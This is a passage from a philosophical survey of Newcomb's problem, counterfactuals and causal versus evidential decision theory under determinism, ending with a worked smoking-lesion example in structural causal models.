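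Lewis did not build a distinction between past and future into this ranking. He thought the difference came from the way events leave traces. On his account, a tiny change can make two histories diverge, but bringing them back together would require a separate change for every fingerprint, memory and ray of light. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this explanation fails for thermodynamically irreversible processes, and that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis therefore fails to make the past independent of the present. This is a serious problem for the ranking but less of one for the standard reading, which a causal theorist can adopt without Lewis's explanation of it.

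In Newcomb's problem, the ranking selects a world in which the prediction and the contents of the box are as they actually are, and the agent's choice departs from the actual one only at the last moment. The predictor is wrong in that world, but it can still be trustworthy in the actual one. We can trust a barometer if it responds properly to air pressure, even though it would give a false reading if someone pushed the needle. Likewise, a predictor can respond properly to an agent's character even though it is wrong in the world where only her final choice is different.

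Lewis set backtracking aside for two reasons. The first, which he credits to Jonathan Bennett, is that extensive backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, because we know far too little about how the whole past would have had to differ. The second is that Lewis analyses causation as a chain of counterfactual dependences, and these must be understood on the standard reading. If backtracking dependences counted too, Jim's asking for help today could count as causing yesterday to pass without a quarrel. An agent who wants to know what her act would cause therefore needs the standard reading.

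### Horgan's argument for backtracking

Daniel Hunter and Reed Richter challenged Gibbard and Harper's treatment of these counterfactuals as early as 1978. Terence Horgan made the fullest case for backtracking in 1981. He agreed that the choice has no causal effect on the box, but thought the agent should still use the backtracking reading. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

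1. The agent is virtually certain that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly, and this certainty does not rest on any belief about which choice she will make.
2. She is therefore virtually certain that she will either take one box and get the million, or take both and get the thousand.
3. Worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore irrelevant to her decision.
4. When she asks what would happen if she took one box, she should consider the nearest world in which she does so and the predictor is right, even if its past is slightly different.

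Horgan thought two-boxers had no comparable argument. They say that the agent would either get $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, or get $1,000 from taking both and nothing from taking one. But this is true only if we have already adopted the standard reading of the counterfactuals.

The second half of the first step is essential. The man on the roof is also virtually certain that he is not in a world where he jumps without a net, and if he ignored such worlds, he would conclude that jumping is safe. Horgan can answer that the man is certain because he believes he will not jump, whereas the agent can trust the predictor without any idea what she will do.

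A case of Nozick's is harder to dismiss. A man knows that his father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. The disease also makes people intellectually inclined. He is choosing between graduate school and baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school:

| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Suppose everyone with the disease chooses graduate school and everyone without it chooses baseball. Even before he has any view about what he will choose, the man can be certain that he will be either an academic with the disease or an athlete without it. By Horgan's reasoning, if he played baseball, T would have been his father, so baseball is worth 95 and graduate school −20. Nozick called the advice to play baseball in his version of the case "perfectly wild", since the choice cannot change who the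 man's father was. On the standard reading, graduate school is better by 5 whoever the father is.

A one-boxer can use the tickle defence to answer Nozick's example. If the man can notice his own intellectual inclination before he chooses, his choice gives him no further evidence about the disease, and Horgan's first step fails. Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor is supposed to remain accurate whatever the agent notices about herself. But the defence depends on denying that the correlation between the man's choice and the disease could persist once he knows his inclination. If it did persist, Horgan's argument would still imply that he should play baseball.

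Other critics attacked the first step directly. Isaac Levi pointed out that a predictor can be right about most of the people given each forecast without being right about most of the people who make each choice. Suppose it forecasts one box for 900 people and both boxes for 100, and is right about 90% of each group. Then 90 people from the first group and 90 from the second take both boxes, so half of those who take both find the million. Horgan replied that he was stipulating a good record for each choice, which the 99% version of the problem already includes.

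Ellery Eells thought Horgan's argument was circular, because the agent's certainty could be independent of her choice only if one had already assumed backtracking. Horgan answered that he meant independence from her beliefs about what she will choose, which involves no counterfactuals. He later called this act-independent knowledge. The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) objects that nobody who is really deliberating could have such knowledge of the predictor's accuracy, so it is irrational to believe one is in Newcomb's problem. That seems too strong. People can know that a thermometer is accurate without knowing the temperature or the reading, and a predictor could be accurate because it had modelled the agent's deliberation.

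Craig, following John Ferejohn, defends Horgan's conclusion by defining the states by whether the predictor is right or wrong. If the predictor is right, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it is wrong, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,001,000. Neither choice dominates, and a high probability that the predictor is right favours taking one box. But on the standard reading, the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is right. If the box is already full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. A causal theorist therefore cannot give "the predictor is right" the same probability for both choices.

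### What a two-boxer is trying to achieve

*Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the standard reading, and asks what aim could then justify taking both boxes. An agent who has decided to take both and is confident that the opaque box is empty cannot say that she is doing what will get her the most money, because she still believes that if she takes one box she will get a million. She can say only that she will get more than she would if she took one box.

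According to the paper, such an aim can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it gives her a plain aim, one she can state without a subjunctive conditional, and the act achieves that plain aim. Suppose someone wants above all to make more from a deal than his rival would have made, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. His plain aim is then to make more than $1 million, which justifies choosing an honest deal worth $2 million over an easy one worth $900,000. The two-boxer believes that she would get nothing if she took one box, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she also believes that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, so this aim gives her no reason to prefer both boxes. The one-boxer's plain aim is to get a million.

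A two-boxer can reject the principle, since CDT is meant to compare an act with what would otherwise have happened. She can also try to satisfy it by giving her aim as "to have the thousand dollars in the transparent box", which contains no subjunctive and which only taking both boxes achieves. The one-boxer will object that the two-boxer wants the thousand only as part of a larger total, but expects a smaller total. They are then disagreeing again about whether her total depends on her choice in the relevant sense. The paper shows how much two-boxing relies on counterfactuals, but Lewis had already accepted that.

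### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe similarly tells a one-boxer called Erica that comparing their winnings is unfair, because Erica had more money in front of her.

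Chloe also reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Suppose the predictor in that game is right about 90% of the people who make each choice. Those who take only the box that may hold the million average $900,000, and those who take both average 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Yet an agent who can see the contents gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and EDT also recommends doing so. A defender of EDT therefore cannot treat average winnings as a general test of rational choice.

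Someone who backtracks even here can still recommend taking one box. Craig comes close to this position when the predictor is God. He says that a well-informed agent who had resolved to take one box and could see the million would not change her mind, because she would know that if she took both, the million would turn out to have been "hallucinatory or in some way unreal". This position is consistent, but it requires her to doubt what she sees in order to keep the counterfactual.

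Lewis did not think his own reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether everyone could agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality is. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Whether that choice was taking one box or taking both, the announcement would make it excellent news, and so rational according to EDT. No such predictor is possible, so a follower of EDT can consistently deny that irrational people could foreseeably end up richer, and Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff.

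A long enough track record can nevertheless lead a causal theorist to take one box. Leslie (1991) imagines having played twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and always finding a message that correctly named the choice. Such a record might make an agent suspect that her choice somehow affects the box. Let c be her probability for this dependency hypothesis, and suppose that if it is true the contents always match her choice. Taking one box is then better by $999,000 with probability c, and worse by $1,000 with probability 1 − c. On average it is better by

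c × $999,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × c − $1,000

CDT therefore recommends one box when c exceeds 0.001. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from a suspicion of this kind, which the agent is supposed to rule out completely in the usual version of the problem. Nozick also thought that if the predictor literally saw the future, there was no puzzle and one should take only the opaque box.

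### Justifying the causal reading without assuming CDT

English usage does not settle which reading an agent should use, because both are available and a conversation about an infallible predictor may well encourage backtracking. Gallow points out that Lewis relied on ordinary counterfactuals on their standard reading, while Skyrms stipulated that his hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence. Eells similarly proposed that every difference between the actual world and the nearest world where the agent acts otherwise must be a causal result of her act. Stipulation avoids the argument about English, but one-boxers can still ask why this is the right kind of conditional for making decisions. Horgan complained that Eells had restated the two-boxers' position without giving a further reason for it.

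Bennett's point about usefulness is a further reason to hold the past fixed in most decisions, and it does not assume CDT. But in Newcomb's problem the agent knows exactly how the relevant part of the past would differ if she backtracked, so the point has little force there.

Two-boxers might appeal instead to what is in the agent's power, but "power" is ambiguous in the same way as "would". Lewis takes the past to be fixed and the future open in the sense that the past would be the same however we acted now, while the future would not. This captures why it seems pointless to choose an act for the sake of a box that someone filled yesterday. But it relies on the standard counterfactuals, which one-boxers decline to use. Horgan gave a parallel argument for one-boxing, in which the agent cannot falsify a perfect prediction and so only has the power to take one box and get the million, or take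 both and get the thousand.

Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to justify the standard reading in terms that avoid counterfactuals. In later work he described Newcomb's problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are both part of being rational. Craig thinks Horgan gave up too easily, and cites Horgan's own variant in which taking both boxes leads to the agent's death. But a two-boxer will say that taking one box would not save her if the predictor has already settled whether she dies. The higher stakes make this reply harder to accept, but they don't change the argument.

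The causal reading's results in other cases still provide a reason to prefer it without assuming CDT. With a single rule, it yields plausible recommendations for both Nozick's would-be academic and an agent who can see into both boxes. One-boxers who backtrack need the tickle defence for the first case, and in the second they must either stop backtracking or recommend leaving a visible thousand dollars behind. Someone who is more confident about taking one box than about either of these cases can reasonably prefer the backtracking reading.

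## Choices in a deterministic world

On the standard reading of a counterfactual, the past stays as it was and only the agent's choice differs. This is impossible without breaking a law of nature if the laws are deterministic, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, settles its state at every other time. Suppose that under such laws someone drank tea this morning. A world in which she drank coffee instead must either have a different past or break one of those laws.

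Gallow sets out the difficulty as four claims about someone who has made a choice:

1. If she had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had chosen differently, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true, then whatever must be true given both of them would have been true as well.

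Each claim looks right, but they cannot all be true in a deterministic world, where the initial conditions and the unbroken laws together necessitate everything that actually happens. The first, second and fourth claims then imply that everything would have happened just as it did, which contradicts the third.

David Lewis gave up the first claim. On his ranking of similarity, the past stays the same until a small violation of the actual laws, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron, makes her reach for the coffee. Philosophers call such a violation a miracle and call Lewis's view the miracles account.

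In 2016 Cian Dorr gave up the second claim instead. On Dorr's account, the nearest world obeys the actual laws throughout. Its past differs from ours all the way back, but only microscopically, so its large-scale history is the same until about the time of the choice.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells one of Dorr's cases against the miracles account. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. Nancy, his opponent in a public debate, wrongly thinks the law has a few isolated exceptions. On the miracles account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake. That is hard to believe, but Gallow finds Dorr's alternative no easier to believe, because a glass of water does not seem to affect the initial conditions of the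 universe either.

In most decisions, including the usual version of Newcomb's problem, both accounts give the same advice, because a neuron firing differently or a microscopic change in the past would not change whether a box contains money. Arif Ahmed therefore designed decisions whose payoffs depend on the laws themselves, or on the exact state of the distant past.

Skyrms's formula avoids counterfactuals but still faces the difficulty. It uses full specifications, K, of everything the agent cannot influence. In a deterministic world these include the past and the laws, so each K is compatible with only one of her acts. The formula then needs the probability of a consequence given K and an act that K excludes, which is undefined. Toby Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, describes three responses and finds a serious problem with each. We could assume, whatever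 the evidence, that nothing has settled our choice in advance. We could give up the reasoning behind two-boxing. Or we could take into account outcomes we know to be impossible, which leads to the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

### The bet on the laws

Let L be a statement of some particular deterministic laws. An agent is 99% sure that L is true and certain that she cannot influence whether it is. She must choose between two bets. B1 pays $1 if L is true, and B2 pays $1 if L is false. It seems obvious that she should take B1.

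On the miracles account, however, B2 is at least as good:

1. Suppose that if she took B1, she would win. Then L is true in the nearest world where she takes B1.
2. The nearest world where she takes B2 has the same past as that world, until shortly before the choice.
3. Two worlds that both obey L and share a past must also share a future. These two worlds differ in which bet she takes, so they cannot both obey L.
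4. L is therefore false in the nearest world where she takes B2, and B2 pays when L is false. So if she took B2, she would win.

Whenever B1 would win, B2 would win too, so the agent cannot give "if I took B1, I would win" a higher probability than "if I took B2, I would win". Gibbard and Harper's formula uses these probabilities.

For example, suppose she is 60% sure that she will take B1, whether or not L is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it has already failed, so it would be false whichever bet she took.

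| Actual situation | Probability | B1 would pay | B2 would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she takes B1 | 0.594 | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and she takes B2 | 0.396 | $0 | $0 |
| L is false | 0.01 | $0 | $1 |

B1 is worth $0.594 and B2 is worth $0.604. In the first row, B2 would pay only because taking it would have required a miracle. Under the formula, she should therefore bet against a statement that she cannot affect and is almost sure is true. On Dorr's account, the laws are the same in the nearest worlds, so B1 is worth $0.99 and B2 $0.01.

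### The bet on the past

In Ahmed's other case, H is a proposition about the state of the world at some moment in the distant past. The agent is certain that the laws lead to her taking a bet called B3 if H is true and a bet called B4 if H is false.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| B4 | wins $10 | loses $1 |

If she is certain of the laws, she knows that anyone in her position who takes B3 wins $1 and anyone who takes B4 loses $1. But on the miracles account, H has the same truth value in the nearest world where she takes B3 as in the nearest world where she takes B4. If h is her probability for H, the values are:

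- B3: h × $1 − (1 − h) × $10 = $11 × h − $10
- B4: h × $10 − (1 − h) × $1 = $11 × h − $1

B4 comes out $9 better than B3 for every value of h, so this bet is also a problem for Lewis's account. It is not a problem for Dorr's account, on which H would be true if she took B3 and false if she took B4. On that account, B3 is worth $1 and B4 is worth −$1.

In the draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed argues that taking the losing bet amounts to betting against the laws of nature. In our version, suppose the agent actually takes B3, so H is true. In the nearest world where she takes B4, H is still true and she wins $10, but that world contains a miracle. If she actually takes B4, no law is broken and she loses $1. B4 therefore wins only in worlds where a law is broken, and she is certain that the actual world is not one of them. Ahmed compares an agent who takes B4 to someone who hears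 from an oracle that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal but lose all those on clay, and who then bets on Federer on clay. The agent judges the bets by how they do across a range of nearby worlds, although she knows something more specific about the actual one.

A two-boxer might answer that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where CDT also recommends the choice that goes with less money. Ahmed replies that people disagree about Newcomb's problem, whereas everyone he had asked about this bet, in seminars and pubs, preferred the winning option. The causal theorists among them denied that their theory recommended the other option. Ahmed adds that only a very credulous person would believe in an infallible predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

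Ahmed also offers a version without determinism. Suppose a proposition Q about the past is true 20% of the time when people raise their hand and 80% of the time when they lower it. Raising wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. People who raise their hand lose 20 cents on average and people who lower it gain 20 cents, yet CDT favours raising by $2. A committed two-boxer will find this version much less worrying, because it is an ordinary Newcomb-like problem, similar to the one about the smoker and the gene. CDT's advice is harder to accept in Ahmed's deterministic bets because the agent is certain of losing.

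### Bets that trouble Dorr's account

Causal theorists could switch from Lewis's account of similarity to Dorr's, which handles both of Ahmed's bets. But other bets cause the same trouble for Dorr's account.

In Gallow's version of the bet on the past, the agent is certain of the laws and certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet *a* pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise, while bet *b* pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. On Dorr's account, if she takes *a* and wins $10, she would have won $11 with *b*, because the initial conditions would then have been different. If she takes *b* and wins $1, she would have won nothing with *a*. Bet *b* is therefore $1 better in both cases, although she is certain that *a* will pay $10 and *b* will pay $1.

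In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment constructs a bet on the proposition that the laws of nature and the actual state of the universe at noon yesterday together necessitate that the agent keeps her arm down. Raising her arm wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that raising her arm will lose $1 and keeping it down will win $1.

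On Dorr's account, the nearest world where she acts differently has a slightly different past. But the proposition is about the actual world's past, and both worlds have the same laws, so the proposition has the same truth value in both. On this account, raising her arm is therefore $9 better.

| | Lewis: same past, broken law | Dorr: same laws, different past |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on what would change | Ahmed's bet on the laws | Gallow's bet on the initial conditions |
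| Bet on what would stay the same | Ahmed's bet on the past | Kment's bet |

According to Gallow, Dorr suggests we should not trust our judgements about decisions as strange as these. The suggestion has some force against Gallow's bet, because nobody knows the exact microscopic state of the early universe. It has less force against Kment's, because the agent there only needs to be certain of determinism.

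### Elga's proof

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) shows that the problem does not depend on the details of either account. Elga asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident of a deterministic theory, should say that the theory is true, and whether someone should always take two boxes when doing so dominates the alternative. Causal decision theorists are under pressure to answer yes to both questions.

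In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) restates Elga's proof with two bets. An agent makes one by raising her hand and the other by keeping it down. Let D be the deterministic theory, and let H be the proposition that the initial conditions were of a kind that, under D, leads to her raising her hand.

In the first problem, raising her hand pays if D is true, and keeping it down pays the same amount if D is false. In the second, raising it pays a large sum m if H is true and nothing otherwise. Keeping it down pays a small sum t more whether or not H is true, so it corresponds to taking both boxes.

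Suppose she is 99% sure of D and 50% sure of H. She influences neither, so a causal theorist would like both probabilities to stay the same when she supposes that she raises her hand. But on that supposition D can be true only if H is true, so D cannot be more probable than H, and at least one of the two probabilities has to change.

Elga's proof is more general, because it does not assume that either of them stays the same. It assumes that she values each act using the probabilities she assigns on the supposition that she does it, and that these are the same in both problems:

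| Supposition | D and H | D without H | H without D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| She keeps it down | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros are for combinations that she knows to be impossible. The letters stand for positive numbers, and each row adds up to 1.

1. Raising her hand is better in the first problem only if a > d + f.
2. Keeping it down is better in the second only if m × (a + b) < m × d + t, which means that a + b − d < t/m.
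3. A two-boxer keeps her hand down however small t is compared with m. So a + b − d cannot be more than zero, and a is at most d − b.
4. The first and third steps give d + f < d − b, and therefore f + b < 0. This is impossible, because f and b are both positive.

The third step works only if the two-boxer's commitment holds for any ratio of the prizes. With fixed prizes, an agent could give both answers if b + f were less than t/m. But a and e, her probabilities for D on the two suppositions, would then have to add up to barely more than 1, so she could not be confident of D on both.

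To avoid the conclusion, a causal theorist has to reject one of the two answers, reject one of the assumptions about the probabilities, or deny that decision theory applies.

### Joyce's doubt that these are real choices

James Joyce takes the last of these options. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, he argued that an agent in a deterministic case could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, explain why Joyce can still hold that people in a deterministic world sometimes make choices. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can think in terms of rain and no rain, and both leave her options open. In the bet on the past, the payoffs depend on facts that settle which bet the agent takes. Joyce thinks that she is then trying to find out what she will do, rather than deciding what to do.

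The drawback is that CDT then gives no guidance to someone who can see that one bet wins and the other loses. Sandgren and Williamson object that she does not know which bet the past has determined she will take, so she can still deliberate about which to take, as she would about whether to carry an umbrella. It would be strange if merely attaching a payoff to a fact about the past made her unable to choose.

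They also describe a case in which each possible state of the world excludes only one of three acts:

| | State P (excludes A1) | State Q (excludes A2) | State R (excludes A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent has a choice here even by Joyce's standard, because two acts are open to her in every state. If she gives P probability 0.8 and the other states 0.1 each, ordinary CDT values A1 at 80 and each of the other acts at 9. But she cannot get the 100 for taking A1 in P, because P excludes A1. She gets nothing if she takes A1 and 10 if she takes A2 or A3. Joyce's reply does not explain why A1 is the wrong choice.

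### Answering yes to both of Elga's questions

To keep both of Elga's answers, Gallow gives up the fourth of the claims at the start, which lets us combine two things that would have been true. On Gallow's account, a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. A causal model lists some factors and describes how they influence one another. To find out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, we change her choice in the model and hold fixed every factor it does not influence.

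The factors in a model must be distinct enough for every combination of them to be possible. A model that includes the agent's choice and whether a law is broken supports the claim that, if she had chosen differently, no law would have been broken. Another model, with her choice and the initial conditions, supports the claim that the initial conditions would have been the same. But no correct model includes all three factors, because once the initial conditions are fixed and no law is broken, only one choice is possible. We therefore cannot combine the two counterfactuals to conclude that she would have chosen as she actually did.

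An agent can then hold D fixed in Elga's first problem and H fixed in the second, and so give both answers. Elga's proof does not apply, because it needs one set of probabilities for all combinations of D and H.

However, the account gives no answer when a bet depends on the laws and the initial conditions together. Suppose that *a* pays $10 if no law is ever broken and the initial conditions were c, and nothing otherwise, while *b* pays $1 if both hold and $11 otherwise. Gallow is unsure what to choose, because two facts can each be outside an agent's control while their combination is within it. An agent with a coin in her pocket cannot make it land heads and cannot make it land tails, but she can make it land one way or the other by tossing it. This doubt about control is reasonable, but it is harder to doubt that *a* is the better bet, because the agent is certain that no law is broken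 and that the initial conditions were c, and so is certain that *a* will pay $10 and *b* will pay $1.

Gallow's account also seems to give the wrong answer in Ahmed's original bet on the past. In that case, B4 came out $9 ahead because H stayed the same whichever bet the agent took.

Fusco defends both answers by rejecting the assumption that the agent brings the same beliefs to both problems. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor. The agent is confident that they predict her choice correctly, whatever she chooses, but she does not know what they predict because she does not know the exact initial conditions. In Elga's second problem, H is then just the statement that D predicts she will raise her hand.

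As the agent starts to lean towards one choice, she gains evidence about this prediction. She should become more confident of H if she comes to expect that she will raise her hand, and less confident if she comes to expect that she will keep it down. In Skyrms's theory of deliberation, an agent's leanings change her beliefs, which then change the values of her acts. Fusco uses this theory to argue that the agent need not evaluate the acts in Elga's two problems from a shared starting point.

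Fusco gives up the idea that an act has one value throughout a decision, and lets the value depend on what the agent currently expects to do. Causal theorists have some independent reason to accept this, since Mary, in Egan's example, also learns something about her aim when she finds herself about to shoot.

### Giving up two-boxing when the laws make the prediction

According to other replies, an agent should sometimes choose a dominated option. Sandgren and Williamson's example is Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. She is offered a bet that would win her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and lose her $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the proposition is true, the laws determine that she does not bet. Under ordinary CDT, the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she could win only if the laws were different, so by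 betting she can only lose $10.

Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win if she bet, but they think this counterfactual is irrelevant to her decision. Their rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps:

1. For each act, set aside the states in which doing it would break a law.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Work out the act's value in the usual causal way.

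For Simone, this leaves only the state in which betting costs her $10, so she should refuse. In Ahmed's bet on the past, it makes B3 worth $1 and B4 worth −$1. In the case with three acts, A1 is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each.

The same state can now have different weights for different acts, which EDT allows but ordinary CDT does not. Sandgren and Williamson insist that their rule is still causal. They exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because the act is good or bad news. Their theory agrees with EDT about the bet on the past, but for different reasons.

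It is harder to settle how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break a law. Suppose she is only 99% sure that H's truth value determines her bet in the way described. If the rule requires certainty, it excludes no outcome and she should take B4, although people who take it lose $1 about 99 times out of 100. If she then became certain, the advice would reverse. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring only high probability, or knowledge, but do not choose between these options. They leave the bet on the laws for later work.

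Kment's rule changes gradually with the agent's beliefs. Kment starts from the idea that an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not affect, and that considering worlds where such facts are different is "a form of wishful thinking". She should follow CDT if those facts leave several acts open, and EDT if they determine what she does. When she is unsure which is the case, she should take an average of the two evaluations, weighted by her beliefs about which is the case.

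Both of Ahmed's bets then come out as most people expect, at least in the versions where Kment shares the usual verdict. But the rule has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the weight on EDT is simply the agent's probability q that past facts and the laws determine her choice, and that the predictor is 99% accurate either way. EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000, so the average favours one box by

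q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = $980,000 × q − $1,000

An agent should then take one box even if she gives determinism a probability of only just over 0.001. Kment accepts that the view disagrees with ordinary CDT about some Newcomb cases, and replaces the dominance principle with a restricted version. A firm two-boxer is unlikely to accept that such a small probability of determinism should change her choice.

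McNamara tries to keep two-boxing in ordinary cases by making counterfactuals depend more on context. On this view, the context of a decision raises a question, and the nearest worlds are those where that question has the same answer as in the actual world. The agent's choice must not influence the answer, and each possible answer must be compatible with every option. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so B1 is worth $0.99 and B2 is worth $0.01.

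The bet on the past raises two questions. If we hold H fixed, B4 is better by $9. But we can describe the same bet by asking about L:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| B4 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

If L has probability 0.99 and the other two columns have 0.005 each, B3 is worth $0.945 and B4 is worth −$0.945. The agent cannot hold both H and L fixed, because together they leave her only one bet. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed and allows every ranking of the worlds. In such a context, the probability that an outcome would follow an act equals the probability of the outcome given the act. Lewis's triviality proof does not rule this out, because the meaning of the conditional changes with the context. The agent then makes the same calculation as in EDT and takes B3.

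Elga thinks the dominance argument applies to the bet on the past as much as to Newcomb's problem. McNamara disagrees, because B4 dominates B3 only on some of the permitted readings, whereas two-boxing dominates on all of them. A one-boxer might ask why Newcomb's problem does not also raise a second question, such as whether the predictor is right. McNamara answers that the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is right, so we cannot hold that fixed.

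This answer works for an ordinary predictor but does not cover one who deduces the agent's choice without error from the laws L and the state of the world long ago. The agent cannot influence whether L is true, and this question is compatible with both options and relevant to what each would pay. It therefore seems to count as a second question by McNamara's own conditions, and the calculation then favours taking one box. So the agent should take both boxes if the predictor used a personality test, but only one if the predictor used the laws of physics.

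## Counterfactuals as interventions in a structural causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others had already developed a precise version of Gallow's method of changing the agent's choice in a causal model. We write equations for how things depend on one another, replace one equation, and solve the rest again, instead of looking for the most similar possible world.

### Equations that run in one direction

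A structural causal model (SCM) contains an equation for each variable we want to study, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and a background term that covers whatever else affects it. All of the model's randomness comes from a probability distribution over the background terms. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) also requires the background terms to be independent of one another and excludes loops in which a variable would be one of its own causes.

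In an example philosophers call the smoking lesion, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The risk of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, and smoking has no effect on that risk. Let L, S and C stand for having the lesion, smoking and getting cancer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The background terms r₁, r₂ and r₃ are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

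- L = 1 if r₁ < 0.2
- S = 1 if r₂ < 0.8 (with the lesion) or r₂ < 0.2 (without it)
- C = 1 if r₃ < 0.5 (with the lesion) or r₃ < 0.05 (without it)

Otherwise each variable is 0. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models the same problem with an assignment sign in place of the equals sign, because causation runs only from the right-hand side of each equation to the left. The lesion can change whether someone smokes, but smoking cannot change whether they have the lesion. A causal graph shows these dependences without the numbers, using an arrow from each variable to any variable whose equation contains it:

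smoking ← lesion → cancer

The intervention do(S = 1) replaces the equation for smoking with the constant S = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl calls the result a submodel. In this submodel everyone smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, so the arrow from the lesion to smoking disappears.

To see the difference this makes, consider 1,000 people. Of the 200 with the lesion, 160 smoke, and so do 160 of the 800 without it. Half of the 320 smokers therefore have the lesion, but only 40 of the 680 non-smokers do. The probability of cancer is

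- given smoking: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275
- given not smoking: (40 × 0.5 + 640 × 0.05) / 680 ≈ 0.076
- under either intervention: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

An intervention makes people smoke or abstain without changing how many of them have the lesion, so the last figure is the same for both acts. EDT uses the conditional probabilities. CDT uses the interventional ones, and in Pearl's notation its formula is

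U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × V(o)

Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −100:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 − 27.5 = −26.5 | 1 − 14 = −13 |
| Abstain | −7.6 | −14 |

EDT recommends abstaining, and CDT recommends smoking.

The two theories can also disagree the other way round. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a gene that makes people smoke but protects them from cancer, while smoking itself causes cancer. The two effects can cancel out, so that smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Suppose half of all people have the gene, and that 75% of them smoke, compared with 25% of the others. The cancer risks are:

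| | Smokes | Does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lacks the gene | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Cancer then has probability 0.25 given either act, so EDT recommends smoking for the pleasure of it. Under an intervention, the probability is 0.3 for smoking and 0.2 for not smoking, so CDT recommends abstaining. This case is awkward for EDT because smoking raises everyone's risk of cancer, with or without the gene.

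### Pearl's three steps and the three levels of question

The do-operator tells us how common cancer would be in a population if people smoked or abstained. To say what would have happened to a particular person, we also have to use what we know about her. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps, which Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, refer to as abduction, action and prediction:

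1. Infer the background terms, as far as possible, from what actually happened.
2. Replace the equation for the variable in the "if" clause with the value supposed.
3. Recompute the other variables, using the background terms from the first step.

Suppose a woman smokes and has cancer, and we want to know whether she would have had cancer if she had not smoked. Her smoking and her cancer are both evidence of the lesion, which now has probability 0.25 / 0.275, or about 0.91. We also know that r₃ must be below 0.5 if she has the lesion and below 0.05 if she does not. We then set S to 0. Smoking does not appear in the equations for the lesion or for cancer, so neither changes, and she would still have had cancer with probability 1.

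This is the standard reading of the counterfactual. Her actual smoking is evidence about the lesion in the first step, but supposing that she did not smoke gives us no reason to think she lacked the lesion.

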